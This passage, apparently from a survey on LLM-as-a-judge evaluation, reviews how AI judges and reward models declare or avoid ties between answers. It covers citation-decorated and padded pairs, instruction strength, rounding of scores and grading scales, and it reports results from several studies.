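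Judges can also exaggerate differences between whole systems. In *JuStRank*, Gera and colleagues (2025) compare the share of questions on which people prefer one system to another with the share on which the judge prefers it. They model the relationship with the cumulative beta distribution, with both parameters equal to α. If α = 1, the judge's share equals the human share. If α = 2, a human share of x becomes 3x² − 2x³ for the judge, so 60% becomes 65%, 70% becomes 78% and 80% becomes 90%. As α grows, the curve approaches a step, and the judge prefers a system on nearly every question even if people prefer it on only slightly more than half. Gera and colleagues call this property the judge's *decisiveness*.

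The advertising data allow a similar comparison, using four advertisement positions instead of systems. Ai and colleagues fitted Davidson's model to the verdicts and scaled the positions' strengths to add up to 1. For overall preference with marked advertisements, the position after the answer had a strength of 0.364 among people and 0.846 for Claude-Opus-4.6. All eight judges favoured this position more strongly than people did, with strengths of at least 0.460.

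The next table converts the strengths into shares of comparisons won, which are easier to interpret. It covers people, Mistral-Large-3 (which favoured the last position least) and Claude-Opus-4.6 (which favoured it most). The shares leave out ties and the effect of presentation order.

| Comparison (marked advertisements) | People | Mistral-Large-3 | Claude-Opus-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the answer beats before it | 67% | 85% | 94% |
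| After the answer beats early in it | 64% | 69% | 95% |
| After the answer beats late in it | 59% | 65% | 95% |
| Late in the answer beats before it | 59% | 76% | 47% |
| Late in the answer beats early in it | 55% | 54% | 50% |
| Early in the answer beats before it | 54% | 73% | 47% |

Mistral-Large-3 behaves much like a decisive judge. It ranks the positions in the same order as people and widens five of the six gaps. Claude-Opus-4.6 strongly prefers the advertisement after the answer to any other position, but is nearly indifferent among the remaining three, where people have mild preferences. No single value of α could describe both that strong preference and that near-indifference.

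Judges and people disagreed more when the sponsorship mark was removed. People then preferred an advertisement late in the answer (0.352) to one after it (0.281). Seven of the eight judges still preferred the position after the answer, and Claude-Opus-4.6 gave it 0.688. Correcting for exaggeration would not fix this, because these judges prefer a different position from people.

A shortage of ties alone does not produce such gaps, because Davidson's model estimates strength separately from how readily a judge ties. Claude-Opus-4.6 could tie as often as people and still show the same preference. It might have tied more often between early and late positions with marked advertisements, since their fitted strengths were the same and it tied on only 3.4% of all overall-preference comparisons. But the strengths are averages, so there could have been good reasons to prefer the early position in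 some conversations and the late position in others.

People's strengths are also averages over many annotators, which can make individuals look more moderate than they are. If 60% of annotators always prefer the advertisement after the answer and 40% always prefer it late in the answer, the group's share is 60%, although no annotator has a moderate preference. A judge that always preferred the same placement would score 100% and seem to exaggerate compared with the group, even though its preference would be as strong as each annotator's.

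A comparison with a single person avoids this problem. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) studied code that the program Ghidra had reconstructed from compiled software. Such code is hard to read because names like "iVar1" replace the original ones. A language model rewrote it with descriptive names and comments, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the raw and rewritten versions from 1 to 5. One human volunteer, who did not know the hypotheses, scored 20 of the same pairs.

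The judge and the volunteer both preferred the rewritten code in nearly every pair, and their overall scores correlated at 0.77. But the judge rated the rewritten code an average of 3.45 points higher than the raw code for overall usefulness, while the volunteer rated it 1.25 points higher. They disagreed mostly about the raw code, which the judge gave an average of 1.30 and the volunteer 3.00. The judge's gap between rewritten and raw code was larger than the volunteer's in 17 of the 20 pairs.

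The judge and the volunteer were closer on specific qualities than on overall usefulness. The judge's gap exceeded the volunteer's by 1.00 point for naming, 0.75 for structure and 0.40 for comments, but by 2.20 for overall usefulness. So the judge scored the improvements in specific qualities as somewhat larger, and also seems to have given them more weight in its overall score.

This is weak evidence that AI judges exaggerate. The volunteer had no experience analysing compiled software and, when scoring four pairs a second time, gave the same score only a quarter of the time. Asjad notes that either rater could be wrong about the raw code. A developer who used only the ranking would not have noticed the disagreement, but one who used the scores to decide whether the rewriting was worthwhile could reach a different conclusion depending on the rater. In pointwise judging, exaggerating the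 differences between answers would also make equal scores, and therefore ties, less common.

### What one vote per comparison cannot show

Search Arena has one visitor's vote for each battle, and the advertising benchmark scores judges against one retained human verdict for each comparison and question. With only one vote, a pair that everyone finds equal can get the same label as a pair that divides people. It is also unknown how many of the human ties a second person would have matched, so there is no way to tell how far a tie recall of 38% is below what a judge could realistically achieve.

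Cao and colleagues had seven people judge the same 23 pairs. The researchers had picked 21 of them because AI judges disagreed about them. People gave a definite verdict about 91% of the time, but their verdicts often conflicted. When two people both chose a winner, they chose the same one in 62.1% of cases, or 57.6% without the two control pairs. One vote per pair would have recorded most of the contested pairs as clear wins.

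A judge scored against individual votes can get the highest accuracy by declaring fewer ties than people do. Suppose that 45% of people would vote for A, 35% for B and 20% for a tie. A judge that picks A will match a random vote 45% of the time, and a judge that declares a tie will match it 20% of the time. If every pair were like this, the most accurate judge would never declare a tie, although people would in a fifth of comparisons.

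The same judge would be a poor guide to how people feel about each pair, since it would report a clear winner where fewer than half of them prefer that answer. It would also break Ai and colleagues' instruction to declare a tie when the difference is subjective or unclear. Whether its tie rate is a fault depends on whether developers want it to predict the most likely vote, predict the distribution of votes or judge the answers themselves.

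When raters disagree about which of two answers is better, a verdict for either one can still reflect a real difference between them. The seven raters often disagreed about which answer was better, but they agreed 92.3% of the time about which had more of a given quality, such as detail or warmth. Similarly, when two AI judges chose opposite winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of such qualities, on average. For instance, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about a home workout, yet all 19 found the second answer more specific.

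That high figure covers only qualities on which both judges gave the same answer in both presentation orders, about 22% of cases. With a single reading of each pair, judges agreed no more often about qualities (76.5%) than about winners (76.7%). The judges' opposing verdicts probably reflect different priorities in some cases and unstable readings in others, but the published averages do not show how many of each there are.

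## Tests on answers built to be equal or nearly equal

Because a human tie is weak evidence that two answers are equal, researchers also build equal pairs. They take an answer and make a second version that is equal on the quality the judge has to assess, so a tie is the right verdict regardless of taste. They can also add a small flaw to one version to check that a judge that declares ties on equal answers still detects unequal ones.

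### Identical answers

The simplest pair of equal answers is one answer shown twice. Zhao and colleagues used such pairs as a control in TraceJudgeBench, their collection of answers with and without citations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 1,200 verdicts on identical pairs and DeepSeek V4-Flash gave 400, and all were ties. GPT-5.5 was not tested on this control. The results show that the other two judges can declare a tie, but identical answers are an easy case for a system that can match two texts word for word.

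*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) proposes routinely testing whether a judge names a winner between two identical inputs. The paper calls such a verdict "dark current", after the signal that remains in a light sensor in complete darkness. It recommends reporting results separately for different kinds of input, such as blank and ordinary text, because a failure on an odd case can otherwise look like a general fault.

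A judge that always declared a tie would pass this test but be useless, so the paper also tests whether the judge is useful. In the main experiment, on 102 benchmark cases, the judge passed the first test but failed the usefulness test. Other configurations were useful, but there was not enough evidence that their error rate on identical inputs was low.

### The same answer with citations added

Most of TraceJudgeBench consists of pairs that differ in appearance. For example, one question from HotpotQA, a collection whose questions require facts from more than one article, asks whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The plain version answers yes and gives the evidence that both were American. The decorated version is the same text followed by a citation block that repeats the source sentences. Zhao and colleagues made 200 such pairs from HotpotQA and 200 from FinQA,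 whose questions require calculations from financial data. They also collected 1,000 natural pairs, which they did not alter, in which the final answers match but the display of sources differs.

The ordinary prompt asked which answer was better overall and allowed a tie. The table gives the share of verdicts in percent.

| Judge | HotpotQA: decorated / tie / plain | FinQA: decorated | Natural pairs: decorated / tie / plain |
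|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.8 / 14.2 / 0.0 | 83.5 | 93.5 / 6.4 / 0.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.9 / 48.8 / 0.2 | 42.3 | 22.8 / 77.1 / 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 47.2 / 52.5 / 0.3 | 44.2 | 24.6 / 74.4 / 1.0 |

These judges almost never picked the plain version, whereas a judge that guessed when it saw no difference would pick it about as often as the decorated one. Their unsupported verdicts therefore do not cancel out over many comparisons, and nearly all of them favor a system that displays sources.

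The researchers added the elements of the decoration one at a time to find out which mattered. Each cell below gives the percentage of verdicts for the altered version, then for the plain one. The remaining verdicts were ties.

| Addition | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full citations | 74.5 / 0.2 | 51.5 / 0.0 | 46.8 / 0.0 |
| Source names only | 58.8 / 0.0 | 28.2 / 0.0 | 9.5 / 0.0 |
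| Citation layout without content | 0.0 / 48.0 | 0.0 / 2.0 | 12.2 / 0.5 |
| Evidence text without sources | 0.0 / 83.8 | 0.0 / 1.2 | 0.0 / 16.5 |
| Sentence numbers only | 0.0 / 4.5 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 1.0 / 0.2 |
| Padding | 0.0 / 99.5 | 0.0 / 99.8 | 0.0 / 92.2 |

Naming sources helps an answer win comparisons, but extra length does not. The last row also raises a problem for the whole method. Padding doesn't change an answer's substance, so under the rule for these pairs a tie is correct and all three judges were wrong almost every time. But few readers would object to a judge that preferred the version without filler.

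*Judging the Judges* (2026) has the same problem. Its collection of 375 pairs includes padded answers, for which the expected verdict is a tie, but the paper also treats a preference for the shorter version as a sign that a judge responds to quality. To test whether judges respond to length or content, the researchers added 25 pairs in which they had cut one answer short, so that the longer one is more complete. A judge that favors length picks the longer answer in both sets, while a judge that responds to content picks it only when it contains more. The collection also pairs answers from Gemini with answers from Claude, again with a tie as the expected verdict, although two models' answers to the same question may well differ in quality.

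A similar objection applies to citations, which can make an answer easier to check. Zhao and colleagues had two people assess 200 of the natural pairs, and both called 183 of them equivalent. But "equivalent" meant only that the two answers were equally correct, and the AI judges were asked a broader question.

The comparison with people is fairer on the 100 pairs in which the plain answer is slightly more specific and the other has citations, because the annotators also gave an overall preference on these pairs. At least one annotator declared a tie on 96 of them. GPT-5.5 chose the less specific answer with citations in 50.5% of comparisons, DeepSeek in 24.5% and Claude in 10.0%. Claude chose the more specific answer in another 38.5%, so it named a winner in nearly half. The annotators had first answered questions about whether the citations added anything of substance, which may have made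 them less likely to prefer the answers with citations.

### Five strengths of instruction

Zhao and colleagues then tested how far instructions could change these verdicts. They wrote prompts at five levels:

| Level | Instruction to the judge |
|---|---|
| 0 | Choose the better answer overall, or a tie if they are equally good |
| 1 | Do not prefer an answer merely because it looks cited |
| 2 | Ignore citation format, source labels, length and polish unless they affect correctness or necessary information |
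| 3 | Judge correctness first, then separate equally correct answers by the completeness of their support or the specificity of their reasoning |
| 4 | Declare a tie if both give the same correct final answer, even if their support or reasoning differs |

The researchers ran these prompts on two groups of 100 pairs. The *soft* pairs are those just described, with a difference in specificity that people rarely cared about. In the *moderate* pairs, the decorated answer lacks or weakens a necessary step, and people called only nine of them ties. In one of these pairs, the question is where the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled. Both answers give Coahuila, Mexico, but only the plain one includes the fact that connects the Black Seminoles to the group living there.

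A good judge should therefore declare ties on nearly all soft pairs and few moderate ones. The table shows the percentage of ties for soft pairs, then for moderate pairs.

| Judge | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 32.2 / 0.0 | 78.5 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 1.0 | 99.0 / 1.0 | 100.0 / 98.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.5 / 0.0 | 80.5 / 2.5 | 93.0 / 9.0 | 98.5 / 28.5 | 100.0 / 89.0 |
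| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 70.0 / 0.5 | 97.5 / 3.0 | 98.0 / 17.0 | 99.0 / 21.0 | 99.5 / 85.0 |

Level 1 was enough to stop all three judges from choosing the decorated answer in soft pairs. GPT-5.5, which favoured citations most under the ordinary prompt, gave nearly ideal results at levels 2 and 3. It could already tell the two kinds of pair apart, but the ordinary prompt did not specify which differences should count.

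The same instructions led Claude and DeepSeek to miss differences as well as declare correct ties. At level 3, Claude tied on 42 of the 100 moderate pairs in at least one order of presentation, and DeepSeek on 33. For each judge, only five of those pairs were among the nine that people had called ties. Tie precision was therefore 12% for Claude and 15% for DeepSeek, only slightly above the 9% expected from ties placed at random.

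Most of these misses depended on the order of the answers. Claude declared 57 ties in its 200 verdicts on the moderate pairs, tying in both orders on 15 pairs and in only one order on another 27. On those 27 pairs it picked the better answer in the other order, since it never chose the worse one at this level. DeepSeek tied in both orders on 9 pairs and in only one order on 24.

The Level 4 instruction requires a tie on exactly these pairs, so GPT-5.5, which picked the better answer in only 2% of comparisons, followed this instruction most closely of the three judges. Zhao and colleagues describe the level as a stress test and do not recommend it. Level 3 is stronger evidence of a fault, because its instruction is to use completeness as a tiebreaker, and Claude and DeepSeek often did not.

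How much a judge's performance drops also depends on the material. In 50 further pairs, from FinQA, both answers reach the same figure but one leaves out a step of the calculation. At level 3, DeepSeek picked the better answer in only 46% of comparisons on these pairs, compared with 79% on the HotpotQA pairs, while Claude rose from 71.5% on HotpotQA to 94% on FinQA. Two smaller open models also differed widely in how often they declared ties on the HotpotQA pairs at level 3. Gemma-3-12B tied on 57% of comparisons and Qwen2.5-14B on 8%.

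### Removing the decoration before judging

Zhao and colleagues also tried a remedy that calls the judge twice. In the first call, the judge converts each answer into a record with fixed fields for the final answer, supporting facts, links in the reasoning, missing or weakened support, unsupported claims and remaining uncertainty. The records leave out source titles, citation marks and layout. In the second call, the judge compares the records without seeing the original answers.

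With this method, the three commercial and two open judges picked the better answer in 96.5–100% of comparisons on the moderate pairs. An earlier version, which kept only what mattered for correctness, could remove the difference between the answers.

The method uses about four times as many tokens as a single call and costs 5.3 to 5.9 times as much, or roughly $19–22 per 1,000 comparisons at GPT-5.5's prices. With GPT-5.5, it did no better than the level 3 prompt, which already reached 99% on these pairs.

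The high success rate is also partly due to the design of the record, which has a field for missing or weakened support. The researchers made the moderate pairs by removing or weakening a piece of support, so the first call can find the flaw and the second only has to read it in the record. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show how much each call contributes. Flaws that fit none of the fields would be a harder test.

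The conversion can also introduce differences. In another experiment, each judge compared complete answers with and without citations 400 times. DeepSeek declared 395 ties under the ordinary prompt but 372 with the two-call method, where it chose the cited answer 23 times and the plain one five times. The method worked as intended for GPT-5.5, which chose the cited answer 371 times under the ordinary prompt but declared a tie all 400 times with the two-call method.

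### When both answers are right or both are wrong

Answers can also be equal without being built that way when questions have a known answer. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) used five benchmarks of such questions, covering mathematics, science and factual questions among others. The researchers removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions, collected free-text answers from 10 to 27 models per benchmark, and had a judge compare the answers in pairs without the answer key. In almost 60% of comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong.

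The prompt asked the judge to choose the answer, 1 or 2, that it was more confident was correct, and did not allow a tie. These data therefore cannot show how often the judge would have declared a tie, but they can show what it relies on when neither answer is more correct than the other.

Text repeated after the final answer influenced verdicts. Some models fail to stop after answering, and keep repeating their last sentence or continue with new questions and answers. Remeli and Hardt tested the effect on 500 pairs from Big-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, in which both answers were right or both wrong and neither contained such repetition. OpenAI's o3 preferred answer A in 65% of the original pairs. When the researchers added repeated text to A, its share fell to 29%, and when they added it to B instead, A's share rose to 81%. Averaged over the two cases, the answer with the repetition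 won about a quarter of the time.

On pairs with exactly one right answer, the repetition had no clear effect. The estimate was 7 percentage points, compared with 52 on the equal pairs. Because this test had only 108 pairs, the uncertainty range extends to 21 points, so a modest effect remains possible.

Despite this reliance on appearance, the rankings from the comparisons were close to the models' order by accuracy. On four of the five benchmarks, 6–9% of model pairs were in the wrong order. When Remeli and Hardt used only the comparisons in which both answers were right or both wrong, the average rose to 16%, still far below the 50% expected from chance.

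This is probably because weaker models produce more of the repetition. On Big-Bench Hard, the share of answers containing it ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 97.8% for the very small Qwen3-0.6B. A judge that penalises repetition therefore tends to favour the more accurate model, even when both answers are correct.

Whether such a verdict is unsupported depends on how it is used. A judge that cannot work out the right answer has reason to distrust a text that fails to stop, since repetition was strongly associated with wrong answers. The verdict is therefore some evidence about which model is more accurate, but it is false as a record that one of two correct answers was more correct. A developer who used it as a training label for correctness would train a model to prefer tidy endings. If the label is for overall quality, the verdict is reasonable.

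The signal's value also depends on whether the cue stays linked to accuracy. Suppose model X answers 70% of questions correctly and model Y 60%, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 42% of questions and both are wrong on 12%, so 54% of comparisons are equal on correctness. X alone is right on 28%, and Y alone on 18%. A judge that decides the unequal pairs correctly and picks at random on the rest gives X 55% of the wins and ranks the models correctly. If the judge instead decides the equal pairs by favouring a decoration that only Y uses, Y wins 72% and is wrongly ranked first.

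Zhao and colleagues deliberately produced an error of this kind. They compared four ways of answering 200 questions and scored each by its wins, counting a tie as half a win. With GPT-5.5 as the judge and the ordinary prompt, complete answers scored 98.2% with citations and 66.6% without them. With the two-call method, the scores were 83.2% and 83.0%. Remeli and Hardt found that correcting for length, formatting and the judge's preference for its own model family changed their rankings little. They did not test models optimised to win comparisons, which could learn a favoured style without becoming more accurate.

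Even in their data, the equal pairs were worse evidence of which model was better than the other pairs were. Using only pairs in which exactly one answer was right cut the share of wrongly ordered models from 7.4% to 3.4% on grade-school mathematics and from 7.7% to 3.8% on Big-Bench Hard. A judge that reliably declared ties on the equal pairs might achieve some of that gain without an answer key.

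### Questions with many right answers

Reward models seldom give two answers exactly the same score, and they can favour one valid answer over another for no good reason. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with Ties, a subset of 102 prompts that each have several right answers. For example, "red" and "green" are equally valid answers to "Name a color of the rainbow".

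The score for this subset has two parts. First, every right answer should score higher than every wrong one. Second, the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring right answers. Suppose a reward model gives the right answers "red" and "green" 6.0 and 3.5, and the best wrong answer 0. The right answers are 2.5 points apart, and the lower one is 3.5 points above the wrong answer, so the model passes both parts.

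That example also shows that the test is lenient. In the Bradley–Terry model, which developers commonly use to train reward models, a lead of 2.5 points means a 92% chance of winning. So a reward model can get full marks while strongly preferring "red" to "green", and in best-of-N selection it would choose "red" over "green" whenever both were available. The test only requires that a mistake lower the score by more than an arbitrary choice among right answers does.

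The best models on the full benchmark had quite different scores on this subset. Two versions of LMUnit, an AI judge built for evaluation, scored 90.1 and 90.6 out of 100. Claude Opus 4 scored 83.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro 81.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 67.2. A model also loses points for rating wrong answers above right ones, so a low score does not necessarily reflect arbitrary preferences.

The figures for AI judges are weak evidence of how they would compare two right answers side by side, because Malik and colleagues had judges rate each answer to these prompts separately, from 1 to 10. They found that judges tend to give several answers the same rating. A judge that gives every right answer 10 and every wrong one 1 would get a perfect result on this test, yet might still pick "red" over "green" in a direct comparison.

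Training greatly affected the scores of the reward models that Malik and colleagues built themselves. One based on Qwen 2.5 7B scored 62.4 on the subset when trained on one collection of preferences, 56.0 when trained on another and 87.6 when trained on both. For a Tulu 8B model trained on a single collection, the score ranged from 31.1 to 58.2, depending on the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The highest learning rate gave the lowest scores, and at that rate each further pass lowered them.

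Later researchers have often left this subset out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops it because the evaluation method requires one right answer among four. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) also drops it, and counts any tie for the top score as an error. That rule makes sense when one answer is known to be best, but a developer who tunes a judge only on such questions has no reason to preserve its ability to recognise equal answers.

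### What built pairs leave out

Researchers make a built pair by changing one known thing. Ordinary answers differ in many ways, and people may call them equal because a clearer explanation in one makes up for a useful detail in the other. Weighing such differences is harder than ignoring a citation block. Zhao and colleagues also made many of their pairs from templates, so a judge might pass by recognising the template. They acknowledge that regularities in the text could reveal which version they had altered.

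Results on naturally equal answers can be much worse. *FiRE* (2026) compared AI judges with people on pairs of translations. GPT-4o agreed in only 2.2% of the cases where people had found two English-to-Chinese translations equally fluent. The paper conjectures that models learn during training to look for the best option, and so draw distinctions where people see none. Some of those distinctions may have been real and missed by the annotators.

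Results on length also differ between padded and natural pairs. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, padded answers almost never won. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judges with people across several languages, and when judges named a winner where people had declared a tie, they chose the longer answer 68.7% of the time (50% would mean no preference). The share ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. The two results could both hold if longer answers usually contain something extra that judges reward and people do not care about, but the judges may also have used length as a shortcut when the padding was less obvious.

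## How the answer format changes the number of ties

The GPT-5 experiment mentioned earlier, from *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, used 7,000 pairs of answers to questions from Chatbot Arena. When GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, the two scores were equal in 59.8% of pairs. When it saw both answers together and could choose A, B or a tie, it declared a tie in 3.9% of pairs.

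Equal scores might mean the answers are equally good, or that the scores are too coarse to separate them. In 3,662 of the pairs, the judge's scores were equal but the reference scores differed. When the judge compared the answers directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose from 66.3% where the reference scores were close to 94.1% where they were far apart. This is the best evidence for letting judges declare few ties, because it suggests that many tied scores hide a difference the judge can detect.

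The low tie rate is partly due to the instruction in the prompt that "ties are not allowed unless the responses are truly indistinguishable". In tests by Zhao and colleagues, changing only the instructions moved tie rates by tens of percentage points, so this experiment does not show how often GPT-5 would have declared a tie under a more permissive prompt.

### What counted as right

The reference scores came with the dataset, and the paper does not trace their origin. They probably come from GPT-5 itself. The data closely match an earlier benchmark with a shared author, described in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025). That benchmark also has about 5,000 Arena questions with five answers each, one of them deliberately unhelpful, and its reference labels came from the same version of GPT-5 that judged the 7,000 pairs. If the labels are the same, the 78.5% measures how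 often GPT-5's comparisons agree with GPT-5's scores, and people might agree with those comparisons less often.

There is also some doubt about which model produced the tied scores. The paper attributes them to GPT-5, but they correlated at only 0.47 with the reference, compared with 0.87 for GPT-5.2. Using them to pick the best of four answers achieved 21.0% of the possible improvement over a random choice, whereas using GPT-5's scores achieved 79.8% in a separate pilot on 40 questions. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) reanalysed a public sample of the earlier benchmark, whose judge scores came from the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano.

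If those scores were reused here, the experiment compared a weak model's scores with a strong model's direct comparisons, and the format would explain only part of the drop in ties. The pilot is too small to settle this. But high tie rates are common in pointwise judging. On 500 of the questions, four other judges, including Claude Sonnet 4, gave equal scores in 55–61% of pairs, while GPT-5.2 did so in 24.8%.

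The paper doesn't report separate results for pairs with equal reference scores, but its totals set a lower limit on how often GPT-5 named a winner in those pairs. GPT-5's scores tied on about 4,186 pairs. The reference scores differed on 3,662 of these and were equal on the other 524 or so. When GPT-5 compared answers directly, it declared about 273 ties in total, including 77 among the 3,662 pairs. At most 196 ties could therefore be among the 524 pairs, so GPT-5 named a winner in at least 328 of them, or about 63%.

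Those verdicts are not necessarily unsupported, because two answers with equal reference scores can still differ in quality.

### What the wrong verdicts cost

GPT-5 named a winner in about 3,585 of the 3,662 pairs. If the reference is correct, about 2,814 of those choices were right and 771 were wrong. Choosing at random would have got about 1,790 right. A developer who has to choose one of the two answers is therefore much better off with the direct comparison than with a tie. The mistakes were most common where the reference scores were close, so many of them would have made little difference to quality.

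The balance is different if a tie lets the developer leave the pair out. Suppose a correct verdict earns one point, a wrong one loses c points and a tie scores zero. At 78.5% accuracy, naming a winner is better on average than declaring a tie if c is below about 3.7. Among the closest pairs, where accuracy is 66.3%, the limit is about 2. When the two answers are equally good, naming a winner gains nothing, so any penalty makes a tie the better verdict.

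The paper measures the benefit as the share of the possible improvement over random choice, which rose from 21.1% with scores to 61.2% with direct comparisons. These figures match a simple conversion of accuracy that counts ties as half right and all mistakes as equally bad, so they do not show how much quality was lost through wrong choices.

Direct comparison also did worse than scoring when the judge had to choose among four answers and compared every pair. With GPT-4.1-mini on 100 questions, scoring achieved 26.2% of the possible improvement and comparison achieved 12.3%. With GPT-5 on 40 questions, the figures were 79.8% and 68.6%. In both tests, comparison used more than twice as many tokens as scoring. In a larger test on 3,741 questions, comparison did better, with 51.3% against 20.7% for scoring, but almost none of those questions had a complete set of six comparisons.

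Breaking ties is not useful in itself. In the paper, adjusting five judges' scores for answer length broke some ties and, on average, raised the achieved share of the possible improvement by 2.6 percentage points. But the adjusted scores picked the better answer 3.7 percentage points less often, because length is a poor guide to which of two similar answers is better.

### How rounding produces ties

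Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to each score it could write. Developers usually keep only the most likely score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) gives an example in which two answers tie because the most likely score for both is 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average scores, weighted by probability, are 3.84 and 3.31.

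The following invented probabilities produce those averages:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 11% | 12% | 19% | 48% | 3.84 |
| B | 20% | 16% | 13% | 15% | 36% | 3.31 |

The verdict depends on how the developer uses these numbers. The answers tie if the developer keeps the most likely score for each, but A wins if the developer compares the averages, even after rounding them to 4 and 3. If the developer instead draws one score at random for each answer, A wins 47% of the time, B wins 28% and they tie 25%.

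Wang and colleagues tested four judges on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs with one preferred answer each, and on pairs from MT-Bench. The probability-weighted average of a judge's possible scores was more accurate than its most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. On a nine-point scale without written reasoning, GPT-4o's most likely scores tied on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and its averages favoured the right answer in 72% of those ties. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B tied on 35% of pairs, and its averages favoured the right answer in 69% of those. These results are firmer evidence that score ties can hide useful information, because the average and the most likely score come from the same model's probabilities and the labels do not come from the judge.

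A finer scale can recover much of that information. When Wang and colleagues switched to a 99-point scale and rounded GPT-4o's averages to the nearest point, ties fell from 16% to 3%. On the remaining ties, the unrounded averages were right only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. GPT-4o's scores seem to contain almost no useful information about those pairs, whereas rounding had caused many of the original ties.

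The finer scale did not reduce ties when GPT-4o's most likely score was used. Those scores tied on 20% of pairs, slightly more often than on the coarser scale. A judge may use only a few of the available numbers. In the sample Sood studied, 61% of GPT-4.1-nano's scores were exactly 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two scores drawn independently from that sample would tie at least 37% of the time, however many decimal places the scale allowed.

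Some of those ties were probably appropriate. GPT-4.1-nano gave equal scores in 12 of 14 comparisons between two runs of the same system, and in nine of 15 between systems that differed in their prompts, but in only 2 of 20 comparisons with a deliberately unhelpful system. Across the 29 comparisons without the unhelpful system, it separated eight pairs and agreed with GPT-5 on four of them. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that when GPT-4.1-nano tied a close pair, it had little information about which system was better.

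### When more winners mean more overconfidence

RewardBench has a preferred answer for every pair, and Wang and colleagues tested accuracy on MT-Bench using only the 1,132 of 1,814 pairs on which people were unanimous. A tie earns only half a point, which favours judges that pick a winner.

A second measure covers the full set of MT-Bench pairs, including those on which people disagreed. It is the squared difference between the judge's verdict (1 for A, 0 for B, 0.5 for a tie) and the share of people who preferred A. If 60% of people prefer A, a verdict for A has an error of (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, while a tie has an error of (0.5 − 0.6)² = 0.01.

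When Wang and colleagues used the finer scale with rounded averages, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B became more accurate on the unanimous pairs, but their squared error on all pairs increased. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 80.2% to 82.7% and its error from 0.146 to 0.182. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 80.7% and its error from 0.145 to 0.180. The additional winners were often right on clear pairs but made the judges look too certain on contested ones.

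Developers can avoid this trade-off by keeping the strength of the preference, so that a slight preference counts as slight, instead of only naming a winner. On the nine-point scale, a graded verdict based on GPT-4o's average scores had an accuracy of 83.2% and an error of 0.097, better than the rounded averages on either scale.

### Written reasoning narrows the spread

Many prompts ask the judge to explain its reasoning before it gives a verdict. Wang and colleagues found that such reasoning concentrates the judge's probabilities on fewer scores. On RewardBench, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, fell from 0.103 without reasoning to 0.039 with it. When GPT-4o chose directly between two answers, the figure fell from 0.065 to 0.002.

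They attribute this to the model committing to one line of argument, so that its final verdict follows from what it has already written. The average score is then close to the most likely score, so it adds less information. When the reasoning was removed, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72.7% to 79.3% using average scores, but only from 69.6% to 72.2% using the most likely scores.

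Reasoning still helped some judges. When comparing answers directly on MT-Bench, Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for evaluation, chose the right answer 75.4% of the time with reasoning and 33.4% without it. Removing reasoning from every prompt to reduce rounding ties could therefore make some judges less accurate. The narrow spread also does not prove high confidence in the verdict, since a different explanation might have led to a different one.

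### Shorter and longer scales

A finer scale produces fewer ties, but it does not necessarily bring a judge's scores closer to people's. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 people and six language models rate the same 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Across all tasks, the average human and model scores agreed best on the 0–5 scale and worst on the 0–10 scale.

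These results do not conflict with those of Wang and colleagues. Li and colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, so a rater could express the same opinion as 3.5 out of 5 or 7 out of 10. They therefore tested the effect of the scale's range, not the number of available levels. They also measured how closely people and models agreed on the score of a single item, rather than whether two answers to the same prompt received equal scores.

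Their results show that changing the scale can change a judge's assessment of an answer as well as how the score is rounded. After the researchers converted all scores to a common range, each model's scores agreed closely across scales on tasks such as rating how similar two sentences are, but much less on the open-ended answers in MT-Bench and the summaries in SummEval. So if two answers tie on a 10-point scale but not on a 100-point scale, the finer scale may have revealed a small gap, or the judge may have assessed the answers differently.

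### Adding a tie option to the same prompt

The experiments so far changed the scale or the whole task. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared two nearly identical prompts, one that required a winner and one that also allowed a tie if the answers were equal or the judge could not decide. With both prompts, GPT-4-Turbo compared the answers of three similarly capable models to 805 instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests, and gave a short explanation before each verdict.

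Xu and colleagues report how consistent the verdicts were, but not how many ties the judge declared. When it had to pick a winner, GPT-4-Turbo kept the same preference in both presentation orders for all three pairs of models on 301 instructions. When it could also declare a tie, that number fell to 210.

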